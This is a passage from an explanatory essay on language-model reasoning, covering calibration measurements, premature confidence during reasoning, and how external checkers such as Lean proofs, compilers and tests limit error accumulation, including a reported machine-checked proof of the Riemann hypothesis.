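Average confidence rose from 95% to 98%, but accuracy rose by 28 points, so overconfidence fell by half. The researchers' argument relies instead on the expected calibration error (ECE), which rose to 0.104 with light reasoning before falling again. The ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in that difference but not in the ECE. The reported ECE figures therefore cannot be right if the rest of the table is. The researchers also had to discard more than half of the responses. The experiment is very weak evidence about how reasoning affects calibration, and the little evidence it provides points to less overconfidence.

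Interrupting a model is a better way to find out whether it settles on an answer too soon. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning at eleven points from beginning to end and had it answer immediately. If the early answers match the final one, the reasoning in between probably did little to determine it.

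On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, another language model found an average of 0.47 logical flaws in responses of this kind, compared with 0.17 in responses in which agreement grew gradually. The difference was smaller on three other tests, where responses of this kind had 1.1 to 1.3 times as many flaws. The pattern also held among correct answers. In one typical flaw, the model argued for one option and then chose another.

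Early agreement became more common as Qwen3 base models grew from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. A model that already knows the answer will also give it from the start, so this increase isn't necessarily the weakness of larger models that Gai and colleagues take it to be. Early commitment is a problem only when the question requires working out. On hard arithmetic puzzles, adding a reward for gradual progress raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 19% to 61%, so its original reasoning fell short of what the same network could learn to do.

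### What a checker adds

A model that checks its own work may repeat its original mistake. An independent checker can stop errors from accumulating. Suppose a program tests each of 100 steps, and the model redoes any step that fails. A model that is right 99% of the time needs about 101 attempts on average and always finishes. A model that is right half the time needs only about 200 attempts. Without the checker, its chance of getting all 100 steps right would be less than $10^{-30}$.

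With a checker, the work a task requires grows in proportion to its length, whereas without one the chance of success shrinks exponentially. Miranda concludes that the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker, not between autoregressive models and some other kind. However, a checker does not find the solution, so a model can take many valid steps without getting closer to one.

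Mathematics has the strictest checkers. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. After several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

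An unchecked model could get no more than about one line in 25 million wrong to have even a 50% chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake. A later version of the proof has 76,000 lines, so the limit would be about one in 110,000. Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No one needed to show that Alpöge or Claude was this accurate, because Lean would have rejected a faulty line regardless of who wrote it.

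A lower error rate would also have left readers unsure whether this proof was correct. With a checker, they do not have to rely on the model's confidence. They still have to make sure that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean checks the proof only against the statement as written.

A checker that misses some errors helps much less than one that catches them all. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right and its checker catches 87% of the mistakes, which is the share of its own false claims that GPT-4 recognised. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 88%, but it still halves with every 530 or so additional steps. An incomplete checker therefore has the same effect as a lower error rate. It helps even less if it tends to miss the kinds of mistakes the model makes, as another language model trained on similar text might.

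### Fields without a complete checker

Software can be partly checked. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and tests reveal many other faults, but a program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input no one tried. Developers can prove some programs correct, with software checking the proof as Lean does for theorems, but only if someone has stated precisely what the program should do.

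In law and scholarship, a program can confirm that a source exists and contains a given quotation. Judging whether the source supports an argument requires interpretation, and models with web search still made most of their mistakes here in HalluHard. Medical advice is harder to check, because its effects may take months to appear and a patient might have recovered anyway. People can eventually check a forecast against the outcome, but only after they have had to act on it.

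Many long reports mix all of these. For instance, a computer can check the sums in a business plan but not the assumption that customers will want the product.
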